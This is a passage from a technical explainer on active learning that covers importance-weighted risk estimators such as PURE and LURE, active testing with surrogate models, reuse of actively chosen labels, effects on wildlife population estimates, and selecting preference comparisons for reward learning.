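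Keeping track of the survivors is difficult for most models, so *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* replaces them with two fits. The learner finds the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error, then the best one that gives the new item the opposite label. If $G$ is the gap between their weighted errors, the probability of querying item $k$ is roughly

$$\min\left\{1,\;\left(\frac{1}{G^2}+\frac{1}{G}\right)\frac{C_0\ln k}{k-1}\right\},$$

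where the constant $C_0$ controls how many labels the learner requests. With $C_0 = 2$ and 10,000 items already seen, a gap of 5 percentage points gives a probability of 77%, and a gap of 20 points gives 5.5%. When changing one label would cost the learner a lot of accuracy elsewhere, the existing labels already settle the question.

Beygelzimer and colleagues trained a linear classifier with loss-weighting to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. It did about as well as a passive learner that used all 2,000 labels, while requesting fewer than a third of them. A second version set the query probability by how much ten decision trees disagreed, with a minimum of 0.1. It matched the passive learner with 65.6% of the labels.

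These savings may be overstated, because the passive learner may not have needed all of its labels either. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* more usefully compares learners with equal numbers of labels. With decision trees, the active learner had only a minimal advantage on 3s and 5s, a moderate one on all ten digits, and a substantial one on KDDCUP99, a dataset with much less noise.

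### What the weights can't restore

Ten labels, each with a weight of 100, give a region of 1,000 items the right total influence, but they reveal much less about where a boundary runs through it than 100 labels would. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) argues that, for this reason, no single chosen sample can suit every later model. Every active learner takes fewer labels from some regions than random selection would, and a model that depends on the detail in those regions would learn more from a random sample.

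They also built a case in which the weights made the classifier worse. The data had two dense clusters surrounded by a wide ring of outliers, each with the opposite label to its nearest cluster. A linear classifier chose the queries, and the researchers then trained a quadratic classifier on the weighted sample. It did consistently worse than the same classifier trained on random data, and in many runs a single heavily weighted outlier had distorted it. The effect was hard to produce because the ring had to have just the right density, and linear classifiers weren't affected.

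Weighted risk estimates are unbiased even for hypotheses outside the learner's class, but they can be very noisy. The proof in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* shows that the learner queries with a probability of at least one half wherever its chosen hypothesis differs from the best in the class, so the weights that affect that comparison are at most 2. A different kind of model may differ from its rivals in places where the query probability was tiny, and the weights there are large.

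### Weights for a pool

A *proposal distribution* gives the probability $q$ that the learner picks each item remaining in the pool. Each query removes an item, so these probabilities change from one query to the next.

Weighting the loss on each queried item by $1/(Nq)$, where $N$ is the size of the pool, gives an unbiased estimate of the pool risk only for the first query. After that, the learner can no longer pick the items it has already queried, so the weighted loss equals, in expectation, the pool risk minus those items' share of it.

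*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes an earlier solution by Ganti and Gray, who returned each queried item to the pool so the learner could draw it again. This keeps the whole pool available, but the learner may have to retrain on duplicates, and items drawn early get too much weight.

Farquhar and colleagues instead add back the losses that the learner has already observed. If $L_{i_m}$ is the loss on the $m$-th queried item, each term becomes

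$$a_m = \frac{L_{i_m}}{N q(i_m)} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1} L_{i_t}.$$

The first part equals, on average, the remaining items' share of the pool risk, and the second is exactly the share of the items already queried. Every $a_m$ therefore equals the full pool risk on average, and the mean of the $a_m$ values is the *plain unbiased risk estimator*, or PURE.

PURE still weights early and late queries differently. Suppose a learner picks at random from a pool of four items until it has labelled all of them. The pool risk is then known exactly, and each item should have a weight of 1.

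| Query | Probability of each remaining item | Plain weight | PURE weight | LURE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Second | 1/3 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Third | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |

If every loss is 1, plain weights give a risk estimate of 0.625. PURE gives the correct value of 1, but it counts the first item seven times as heavily as the last, so it would be wrong if the losses differed.

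The *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE, removes this imbalance by giving the later $a_m$ more influence, since they contain more losses that the learner already knows. Farquhar and colleagues multiply each $a_m$ by

$$c_m = \frac{N(N-M)}{(N-m)(N-m+1)},$$

where $M$ is the total number of queries. These factors average 1, so the estimate remains unbiased. Let $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ be the chance that each remaining item would have under uniform selection. Collecting all the terms that contain the same loss gives

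$$\tilde R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q(i_m)} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

If the learner picks uniformly, $q(i_m)$ equals $u_m$, the bracket is zero and every weight is 1. An item the learner was more likely to pick than under uniform selection gets a weight below 1, and one it was less likely to pick gets a weight above 1. LURE generally has lower variance than PURE, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend always using LURE instead.

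### Four items

Suppose a pool holds four items with losses of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the pool risk is 0.40. The learner queries one item, chosen with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With $N = 4$ and $M = 1$, the weight on an item chosen with probability $q$ simplifies to $1/(4q)$.

| Item queried | Probability | Loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hard item | 0.7 | 1 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
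| One of the easy items | 0.3 in total | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.76 | | 0.40 |

The unweighted estimate averages 0.76, almost twice the true risk of 0.40, while the weighted estimate averages exactly 0.40. If the learner makes a second query, choosing among the remaining items in the same proportions, the LURE estimate still averages 0.40, but the estimate with plain importance weights averages only 0.305.

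Weighting also makes this estimate less noisy, because the hard item's low weight partly offsets its high loss. The unweighted estimate is either 1 or 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.37, while the weighted one is either 0.357 or 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

The effect reverses if the learner tends to avoid the hard item. With probabilities of 0.1 for the hard item and 0.3 for each easy one, the weighted estimate still averages 0.40, but it is usually 0.17 and occasionally 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.70. The unweighted estimate averages 0.28, which is too low, but its typical error is only 0.27, so removing the bias makes a single estimate much worse here.

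### Giving every item a chance

LURE is unbiased only if every remaining item has some chance of selection. If the learner never picks certain items, no weight can replace their missing losses, and the estimate is too low by their share of the risk. In the four-group example, a learner that never queries the overlooked group would still estimate zero error for the cut at 50, because all of that cut's errors are in that group.

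Most acquisition functions simply pick the item with the highest score, which gives every other item a probability of zero. There are two easy ways to fix this. A *softmax* turns the scores $s_i$ into probabilities

$$q(i) = \frac{e^{T s_i}}{\sum_j e^{T s_j}},$$

with the sum taken over the remaining items. The constant $T$ controls how strongly the learner favours high scores. With $T = 10$, an item that scores 0.1 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked. With $T = 10{,}000$, an advantage of 0.001 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. Every item still has a positive probability, but for many of them it may be too small to matter in any realistic number of queries.

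The other way is to pick a random item with a small probability $\epsilon$ and the top-scoring item the rest of the time, but the risk estimate then depends almost entirely on the few random items. Suppose a learner makes 100 queries from a pool of 1,000 with $\epsilon = 0.1$. It picks about 90 items by score and 10 at random. LURE gives the items picked by score weights between about 0.001 and 0.1, and the random ones weights between about 9 and 10, so the 90 items picked by score have only about 5% of the total weight. A softmax can avoid this by spreading the probability over many high-scoring items.

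### When weighted training helps

A learner can also train with LURE as its objective, choosing the model with the lowest weighted loss. Farquhar and colleagues tested this first on linear regression. As in the earlier example of misspecification, the true relationship was curved but the model could only fit a line. The pool had 101 points, five of them in a small cluster far from the others. The learner favoured points far from those it had already queried, so it took too many from the small cluster. Over 1,000 runs, weighted training gave a lower test loss than unweighted training. With only a few labels, the weighted line was already close to the line fitted to the full pool.

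They then trained *Bayesian neural networks*, which have a probability distribution over their parameters instead of a single value for each. The networks had about 80,000 parameters and learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. To make the task harder, they replaced 10% of the labels with random ones and made zeros a hundred times as common as nines. The learner started with ten random images and picked one more at a time, using a softmax of BALD scores. After every three queries, they trained separate networks on the same images with and without the corrective weights.

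For a fixed network, the weights removed the bias from the risk estimate, and the variance of the weighted estimate was lower than or similar to that of the unweighted one. But networks trained with the weights had slightly higher test loss and slightly lower accuracy than networks trained without them. Results with the weights were also similar or slightly worse in the other settings, which included FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), a balanced version of MNIST, and networks that used Monte Carlo dropout.

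### Do the two biases cancel?

Farquhar and colleagues explain this by overfitting bias, which makes a flexible model's training loss too low. Active learning can offset this bias because it tends to pick hard items, which raise the unweighted loss. If overfitting lowers an estimate of the loss from 0.30 to 0.20 and selection raises it by 0.10, the errors cancel, and correcting only the selection bias would make the objective worse. On this view, selecting hard items acts as *regularisation*, the term for anything that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

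Their measurements fit this account. In linear regression, the overfitting bias was small compared with the active learning bias, so it could offset only a little of it. On MNIST, the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign. On FashionMNIST, the overfitting bias was much larger, so removing the active learning bias should have made little difference.

In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation on networks that overfit less. A *depth uncertainty network* averages the predictions from its different layers, and can rely on the simpler, shallower ones when it has few labels. If cancellation explained the earlier results, the weights should have helped these networks as they helped linear regression. They used nine standard regression datasets and repeated most experiments 40 times.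 The weights again removed the bias from risk estimates, and the networks did overfit less than networks with Monte Carlo dropout, but weighted training made almost no difference to their test loss.

This is weaker evidence against the cancellation hypothesis than it first appears. The prediction applies only if the active learning bias is much larger than the overfitting bias. The paper's introduction describes the active learning bias as larger, but its section on overfitting gives the opposite order for the three datasets it shows. If the overfitting bias was larger, the hypothesis predicts little benefit, which is what the researchers found. They also used a softmax with $T = 10$, which spreads the queries more evenly than a higher value would, so the weights were closer to 1 and had less effect on training.

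Murray and colleagues also object to the idea of cancellation itself. They argue that the two biases aren't comparable, because one comes from the training data and the other from separate data. In their view, overfitting is part of the model's variance, and variance adds to the error whatever the bias is.

A simpler reason to doubt that cancellation alone can help is that a more accurate loss estimate doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Adding 0.10 to every training loss would also raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.30, without changing the fitted model. To improve the model, the extra emphasis on hard items would have to change which model fits best, and for the better. That may happen, but matching the sizes of the two biases doesn't show that it does.

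Murray and colleagues propose that the weights reduce bias but add about as much variance, so training gains little overall. A few labels are enough to determine the few parameters of a linear model, so the added variance does little harm there. This is plausible, though Farquhar and colleagues' results seem to conflict with it. Weighting gave the risk estimate the lowest variance on MNIST, where it made training worse, and a higher variance in linear regression, where it improved training. Both explanations could still fit these results, because the variance of an estimate for a fixed model isn't the variance of the model that training produces. Farquhar and colleagues also show that the best proposal distribution for estimating a loss differs from the best one for estimating its gradient, which training follows. Neither paper reports how much the weights change the variance of the trained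 networks, so this explanation is also untested.

Murray and colleagues suggest that a difference in $T$ may also matter, and say the earlier linear regression experiment used a $T$ of 10,000. But the appendix by Farquhar and colleagues gives 10,000 for the neural networks and 1 for linear regression, so a $T$ of 10,000 can't explain why the weights helped the linear model.

A third possibility is that weights have little effect on a model that can fit every label. If some setting of the parameters gives zero loss on all the training items, it minimises both the weighted and the unweighted loss. By contrast, a straight line fitted to a curve must trade errors in one place against errors in another, and the weights determine the balance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Byrd and Lipton question the value of importance weighting in deep learning more generally. Such a weak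 effect could explain why the correction often doesn't help flexible networks, but not why it sometimes makes them slightly worse.

More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) extends the theory of importance-weighted learning on streams. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) use LURE to estimate a model's risk, where overfitting to the chosen labels isn't a concern.

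For training, the evidence supports using weights when the model is too simple to fit the data and the sample is badly skewed, but there is little reason to use them with a flexible network. The learner should record its query probabilities in either case, because doing so takes almost no effort and lets someone who later trains a simpler model on the same labels apply the correction. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that researchers can also use the recorded probabilities and the stored data to estimate how a different active learner would have done, without buying new labels.

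## Judging a model from chosen labels

Weighting does little to help train flexible networks, but it works well for measuring the risk of a trained model. Without weights, chosen labels usually make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a fifth of the population is hard, and a classifier gets 97.5% of easy items and 60% of hard items right. Its accuracy is 90% on the population but only 67.5% on 100 chosen items, 80 of them hard. If each hard item counts as a quarter of an item and each easy one as four, the average returns to 90%.

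The size of the error varies between models, so chosen labels can also mislead someone comparing models. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that querying a model's least certain items overstates its loss more if the model is overconfident.

In training, removing the bias from choosing labels actively may not help, because the model also overfits its labels. In testing, the model is fixed before anyone picks a test item, so it can't have adapted to the test labels. Its average loss on random test items is correct in expectation, so the only bias to remove comes from how the test items are selected. This holds only if the test labels play no part in training. If someone uses them to choose the best of fifty models, the winner's score will be too good, and weighting the test items won't correct that.

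### Which items to test

Kossen and colleagues call the careful choice of test items *active testing*. The aim is to estimate the risk with as little variance as possible for a given number of labels, and the best way is to query each item with probability proportional to its loss.

In the earlier pool of four items, for example, the losses are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing each loss by their sum, 1.6, gives the ideal probabilities, which are 0.625 for the hard item and 0.125 for each easy one. With the same weights as before, $1/(4q)$, the weighted loss is $1/(4 \times 0.625) = 0.4$ for the hard item and $0.2/(4 \times 0.125) = 0.4$ for an easy one. The average loss over the pool is also $1.6/4 = 0.4$, so a single label gives the exact risk whichever item the tester draws.

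Nobody can do this in practice, because the tester would need to know every loss in advance. Active testing estimates the losses with a *surrogate*, a second model that predicts the labels:

1. Train the surrogate on the original training data.
2. For each unlabelled test item, calculate the loss that the tested model would have on average if the surrogate's probabilities were correct.
3. Turn these expected losses into query probabilities, with a minimum so that every item has a chance.
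4. Draw an item, get its label, and record the loss and the query probability.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if this is affordable, and return to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, calculate the weighted average of the losses with LURE.

If $f$ is the tested model, $\ell$ the loss and $\pi$ the surrogate's distribution over labels, the expected loss in step 2 is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big).$$

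For squared error, this equals the squared gap between the two models' predictions plus the variance of the surrogate's prediction. An item therefore gets a high probability if the surrogate's prediction is far from the model's or has high variance.

If the tester uses the model as its own surrogate, the surrogate's predictions always match the model's, so the tester is unlikely to query the model's confident mistakes, which contribute heavily to the risk. Suppose the model gives an item a 99% probability of being positive. By the model's own probabilities, its expected log loss on the item is 0.08 bits. A separate surrogate that gives the item a 60% probability of being positive puts the model's expected loss at 2.67 bits, which makes the tester 33 times as likely to query it.

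*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* replaces expected loss as the score with the square root of the expected squared loss, because the variance of the estimate depends on squared losses. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, an item with a 50% chance of a mistake has 50 times the expected loss of an item with a 1% chance, but the new score makes it only about seven times as likely to be queried. This gives the tester more chances to find rare mistakes.

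Good queries for testing a model differ from good queries for training it. BALD, which queries by mutual information, avoids selecting questions whose answers are as random as a coin flip. The model will still get half of those questions wrong, and a tester has to count those mistakes. Kossen and colleagues found that querying by mutual information gave worse risk estimates on FashionMNIST than querying by predictive entropy.

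### How many test labels this saves

Kossen and colleagues first tested models trained on only 250 images. Choosing which test images to label by the model's own predictive entropy worked better than random selection for a Bayesian network on MNIST. It worked worse than random for an ordinary network on FashionMNIST, probably because that network's uncertainty estimates were poor. A random forest was the best surrogate there, although it took little compute to train. A surrogate can be useful without being more accurate than the tested model if it makes different mistakes.

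They then tested networks trained on standard training sets of 50,000 images, with ensembles of similar networks as surrogates. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection to estimate the loss equally well on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it needed about half as many. Making the ensembles more varied helped more than using larger networks, and five small networks made a better surrogate than one large one.

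### Filling in the missing losses

A tester who has a surrogate could also use it to estimate the losses of all the unlabelled items, as *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) does. The risk estimate is the surrogate's expected loss averaged over the whole pool, and the labels are used only to improve the surrogate. The method needs no weights, so the tester can query the item with the highest score.

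In the pool of four, suppose the surrogate predicts a loss of 0.8 for the hard item and 0.3 for each easy one. The average is 0.425, which is 0.025 above the true risk of 0.40. If the tester instead sets query probabilities in proportion to these predictions and makes one weighted query, the estimate is either 0.53 or 0.28. It averages 0.40 but has a standard deviation of 0.12, so the surrogate's estimate is much closer to the true risk.

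The weighted estimate becomes exact once the tester has labelled all four items, but the surrogate's estimate improves only if the labels make the surrogate better. If the surrogate is too simple to learn the pattern of the losses, its estimate stays wrong however many labels it gets.

### Combining predictions with weighted labels

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* uses predictions to reduce the variance of the weighted estimate without letting their errors bias it. It requires a second helper besides the surrogate, a strong existing model that predicts a label for every item in the pool. Let $\ell_i$ be the true loss on item $i$, $\tilde\ell_i$ the loss if the predicted label were correct, and $\tilde R$ the average of $\tilde\ell_i$ over the pool. The method replaces each loss with

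$$\ell_i - \lambda\big(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R\big)$$

and applies LURE to these adjusted losses. The term in brackets averages zero over the pool, so subtracting it leaves the average loss unchanged, even if the predictions are bad.

With the same predicted losses of 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and $\lambda = 1$, the adjusted losses are 0.625 for the hard item and 0.325 for each easy one. They still average 0.40, but they are closer together than the original losses, so the estimate depends less on which item the tester draws. For one uniformly random query, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.35 to 0.13. The method reduces it further by favouring items whose adjusted losses are likely to be large.

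The constant $\lambda$ controls how much weight the predictions get, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary LURE. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the weighted estimate and the correction. For given query probabilities, the best $\lambda$ multiplies the variance by $1 - \rho^2$, which is 0.19 when $\rho = 0.9$. If the predicted losses vary about as much as the true ones, $\lambda = 1$ helps when $\rho$ is above 0.5, and $\lambda = 0.5$ helps when it is above 0.25. At lower correlations, either value can make the estimate noisier. The tester can estimate $\lambda$ from the labels, which adds a small bias that disappears as labels accumulate.

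The table shows the median size of the error in the estimated risk after 500 labels, over 1,000 runs. Each value is the square root of a median squared error that *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* reports. In the first task, the tested model predicts a property of metabolic pathways, and in the second it classifies CIFAR-10 images. The two columns use different losses, so values are comparable only within a column.

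| Method | Metabolic pathways | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Weighted labels (LURE) | 0.0037 | 0.050 |
| Surrogate-based estimate | 0.18 | 0.051 |
| Active statistical inference | 0.0067 | 0.0099 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.0020 | 0.013 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.0033 | 0.010 |
| Prediction-powered, estimated $\lambda$ | 0.0022 | 0.011 |

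With the estimated $\lambda$, the error on CIFAR-10 was less than a third of the error from random selection. By a rough calculation, random selection would need about 3,600 of the 10,000 test labels to do as well.

Part of this advantage comes from the strong predictor, which random selection and LURE didn't have. Active statistical inference, a method by Zrnic and Candès that also combines predictions with chosen labels, did about as well on CIFAR-10. Random selection with the same predictions beat both plain random selection and LURE on every dataset in that comparison. The full method still did better, so the choice of items helped too.

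In a later test, LURE did worse than random selection on CIFAR-10, where Kossen and colleagues had reported a fourfold reduction in the labels needed. The later test used different models and surrogates, and LURE probably did worse because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. LURE's weights keep the estimate correct on average with any surrogate, but a bad surrogate can make the estimate noisier than one from random selection.

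With very few labels, the surrogate-based estimate was sometimes more accurate than the prediction-powered one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 image classes, the prediction-powered method with $\lambda = 1$ did no better than random selection. The method's other advantage is that it provides confidence intervals. On the two tasks in the table, its 90% intervals contained the true risk in 88–90% of runs. The surrogate-based estimate has no valid interval unless the tester makes further assumptions about the surrogate.

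### Reusing labels to train another model

People often keep a labelled dataset long after they have replaced the model that chose its examples. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether such a dataset is still better than a random one. They used four text classification datasets and three kinds of model: a support vector machine, a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short phrases, and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. Each model started with a random 2.5% of the pool and chose further labels by uncertainty sampling, by committee or, for the two networks, by a version of BALD. They then trained every model on every other model's choices and averaged the results of ten runs.

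Models trained on examples they had chosen themselves outperformed models trained on a random dataset of the same size in 60.9% of comparisons, but only in 37.5% when another model had chosen the examples. The table shows the LSTM's accuracy under uncertainty sampling with 20% of the pool labelled.

| Dataset | Random labels | Chosen by the LSTM | Chosen by the CNN | Chosen by the support vector machine |
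|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67.2% | 67.0% | 65.8% | 65.1% |
| Subjective or objective statements | 86.7% | 87.6% | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| Types of question | 71.5% | 73.3% | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| Customer reviews | 68.0% | 66.3% | 66.5% | 66.6% |

Labels chosen by other models hurt the LSTM most in these tests, and many differences elsewhere were under one percentage point. The percentages of wins also don't show how large each difference was. But some losses were severe. On customer reviews, the CNN reached 65.2% accuracy with labels chosen by a committee of LSTMs, compared with 74.1% with random labels. Always guessing the larger class would give about 64%.

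Reusing labels chosen by another model worked better for finding names in text. With 20% of the OntoNotes pool labeled, a simpler statistical model had an F1 score of 77.6% when trained on randomly chosen examples, 79.1% on examples it chose itself and 78.7% on examples a neural network chose.

Lowell and colleagues also note that a team can't tell whether active learning is helping unless it labels a random sample for comparison, which uses up some of the labeling effort saved.

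More recent results are more encouraging for similar models. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) tested whether data chosen by one pretrained language model could help train another, using BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They tried 72 combinations of dataset, selection method and pair of models, with 1,500 labels and 20 starting sets for each. Averaged over the whole run, the transferred data beat random data in 40 combinations, made no significant difference in 15 and did worse in 17. When the researchers left out the first 500 labels, the counts were 56, 11 and 5.

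The selection method also mattered. Over the whole run, entropy sampling produced 11 of the 17 failures, while BADGE, which selects items that are both uncertain and varied, produced two. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that the models have similar decision boundaries overall, and that BADGE samples along the whole boundary while entropy sampling concentrates on one part at a time. They found that transfer worked better when two models would have chosen similar items in a similar order, but the correlations between mismatch in their choices and transfer success were weak, between −0.11 and −0.38.

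These three models have much more in common than a support vector machine and an LSTM, so the results don't overturn the earlier ones. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that even BERT and ELECTRA, which are similar in size and ability, were not interchangeable for choosing data in a name-finding task. Being interchangeable is a stricter test than beating random selection. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment, *Transferable Candidate Proposal with Bounded Uncertainty* (2023) found no advantage over random selection when the later model had a different architecture or training method.

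### Counting animals from chosen recordings

Chosen labels can also distort estimates of animal populations. Ecologists monitor wildlife with microphones and automatic cameras, which produce far more recordings than experts can check. In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) reviewed 164 studies of machine learning in this field. They warn against using actively chosen labels to measure a detector's error rates or set its detection threshold, because estimates of how many animals there are, where they live and when they appear depend on both.

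For example, suppose 2,000 of 100,000 sound clips contain a certain bird. A detector finds 80% of these and falsely flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 1,600 + 980 = 2,580 clips. An ecologist who knows both rates can recover the true number:

$$\frac{2{,}580 - 0.01 \times 100{,}000}{0.80 - 0.01} = 2{,}000.$$

Now suppose the ecologist measures the rates on clips that an active learner chose because they were hard to classify. The detector does worse on these, so it appears to find 60% of the birds and falsely flag 2% of the clips without them. The same formula then gives 580/0.58 = 1,000 clips, half the true number. If the measured false alarm rate were 3%, the estimate would be negative.

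McEwen and colleagues reason from how selection works and don't measure the damage in a real survey. They advise setting aside a separate, representative sample for validation and counting the labels it requires. Few studies do this, which makes active learning appear to save a larger share of labels than it does. In the seven reviewed studies that compared it with random selection and reported a reduction in labels, the average reduction was 64%. At that rate, if random selection required 1,000 training labels, active learning would require 360. But if validation required another 500 labels either way, the total would fall from 1,500 to 860, a saving of 43%.

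A team that recorded how it chose its labels can sometimes use them to estimate properties of the whole population. LURE can average any quantity, not only a loss. If each clip counts as 1 when it contains the bird and 0 when it doesn't, the weighted average estimates the share of clips with the bird. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* mentions a related method for estimating totals, such as the number of birds. The estimate is valid even if the team also trained a detector on the labels, because it uses the experts' answers, not the detector's predictions. The same labels can't provide an unbiased measure of that detector's accuracy, since the detector may have overfitted them.

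Calculating the weights later requires the size of the pool, the order of the queries and the probability of each item when the learner picked it. No one can recover these probabilities from the final model, because the learner changed after each batch of labels. McEwen and colleagues recommend recording at least the selection method with the dataset, so that later users know the labels aren't a random sample. But many learners pick the highest-scoring items without randomness, which rules out a weighted correction, and batch selection can make the probability of each item hard to define. Without usable probabilities, the team needs a new random sample to estimate anything about the population.

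## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

So far, the learner has mostly asked for the label of one item at a time. A system that learns what people prefer usually shows someone two options and asks which is better, because people often find this easier than scoring each option. The learner uses the answers to fit a *reward function*, which gives every option a number, and a second program then learns to produce options with high rewards. A thousand options make 499,500 possible pairs, so the learner has to choose which pairs to ask about.

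### From comparisons to rewards

Most learners assume that the answers follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two options $a$ and $b$ have rewards $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probability. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

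The learner fits the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. If an option's reward is a weighted sum of its features, the difference between two options' rewards is the same weighted sum of the differences in their features. Each pair then acts as a single item in an ordinary logistic regression, so the earlier selection rules apply directly, with pairs as the pool and reward functions as the hypotheses.

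The table shows how BALD, which subtracts the expected noise in an answer from its predictive entropy, scores four pairs.

| Gap $r(a)-r(b)$ according to the posterior | Predictive entropy (bits) | BALD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 under every hypothesis | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 under half, −0.2 under the other half | 1 | 0.007 |
| 3 under half, −3 under the other half | 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 under half, 1 under the other half | 0.63 | 0.07 |

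Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish the first three pairs. In the second pair, which option is better depends on the hypothesis, but one answer is very weak evidence because a person would pick the better option only 55% of the time. In the last pair, $a$ is better under every hypothesis, yet the answer provides ten times as much information as the second pair's because the hypotheses differ on how much better $a$ is.

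### When a near-tie is worth asking about

A near-tie, like any label close to a coin flip, takes many answers to settle. If the true gap in reward is 0.1, people choose the better option 52.5% of the time, and the learner needs about 1,500 answers to identify it with 95% confidence. With a gap of 1, about 14 answers are enough. Choosing the worse option in the near-tie also lowers the reward by only 0.1.

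But some pairs with an even prediction are still worth asking about. If the learner is slightly and equally unsure of the gap in two pairs, it learns more from the pair with the smaller gap. This is because the information one answer gives about a small change in the gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of preferring $a$. This quantity is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.045 at a gap of 3.

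A 50/50 prediction can also come from a lack of knowledge rather than noise, and the answer may then be very informative, as in the third row of the table. BALD can distinguish these cases only if its posterior is accurate.

### Robots and video games

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated car to drive by asking people to compare pairs of trajectories. Their system generated trajectories that obeyed the car's physics instead of choosing them from a pool. It designed each pair so that the person's answer would rule out as much of the space of reward functions as possible. In the driving simulation, this converged on the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their queries or didn't generate them. The researchers then ran a user study in which real people gave the answers.

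This rule, called *volume removal*, often shows people two very similar trajectories, according to *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for learning rewards from preferences. The learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the answer, and the rule scores a pair by how much total weight the answer is expected to remove. If the learner gives $a$ a probability $P$ of winning, the score is $2P(1-P)$, which is highest at $P = 0.5$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two identical trajectories get this maximum score because every hypothesis gives them equal chances of winning. Either answer then halves every hypothesis's weight, so their relative plausibility doesn't change and the learner finds out nothing.

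*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) replaces volume removal with information gain. It describes the new score as a balance between how much a correct answer would teach the robot and how confidently the person could answer. These are the two terms of BALD, so the correction for noise also makes the questions easier for people to answer.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to neural networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called them equal or said they couldn't compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds per query and answered hundreds or thousands of queries for each task. In other runs, a program answered using the task's true score.

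Christiano and colleagues used bagging to train a committee of reward predictors. Their learner generated many pairs of clips and asked about those where the predictors' forecasts of the answer varied most. If every predictor gives a pair a probability near 0.5, the forecasts hardly vary, so this rule doesn't favor pairs that the predictors agree are nearly tied. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation, though, and found that on some tasks it led to worse performance than random queries.

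They also changed the Bradley–Terry model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button or misjudge even an obvious case. Without this assumption, one wrong answer on a pair whose predicted rewards differ by 10 has a log loss of 14.4 bits, enough to distort the fitted rewards. With it, the loss is 4.3 bits.

Later work found no general remedy. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation, tested several explanations for these mixed results and concluded that the benefit over random queries depends strongly on the environment and the task. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tried ensembles of language models trained on human comparisons and found no benefit from active learning over random sampling. On an artificial dataset, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate where its members agreed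 more closely. A learner can't pick informative pairs if its uncertainty estimates predict its errors so poorly.

### Pairs with a large gap

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about language models. Both use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of the preferred response to a prompt relative to the rejected one, without first fitting a separate reward model.

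*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports large savings. For each prompt, 30 openly available language models from 12 families each write a response. An ensemble of small networks predicts each response's reward with an uncertainty range, and a selection rule uses these predictions to pick two of the 30. A large language model, not a person, then scores both responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The response with the higher average score counts as preferred, and the ensemble trains on the result before the next batch.

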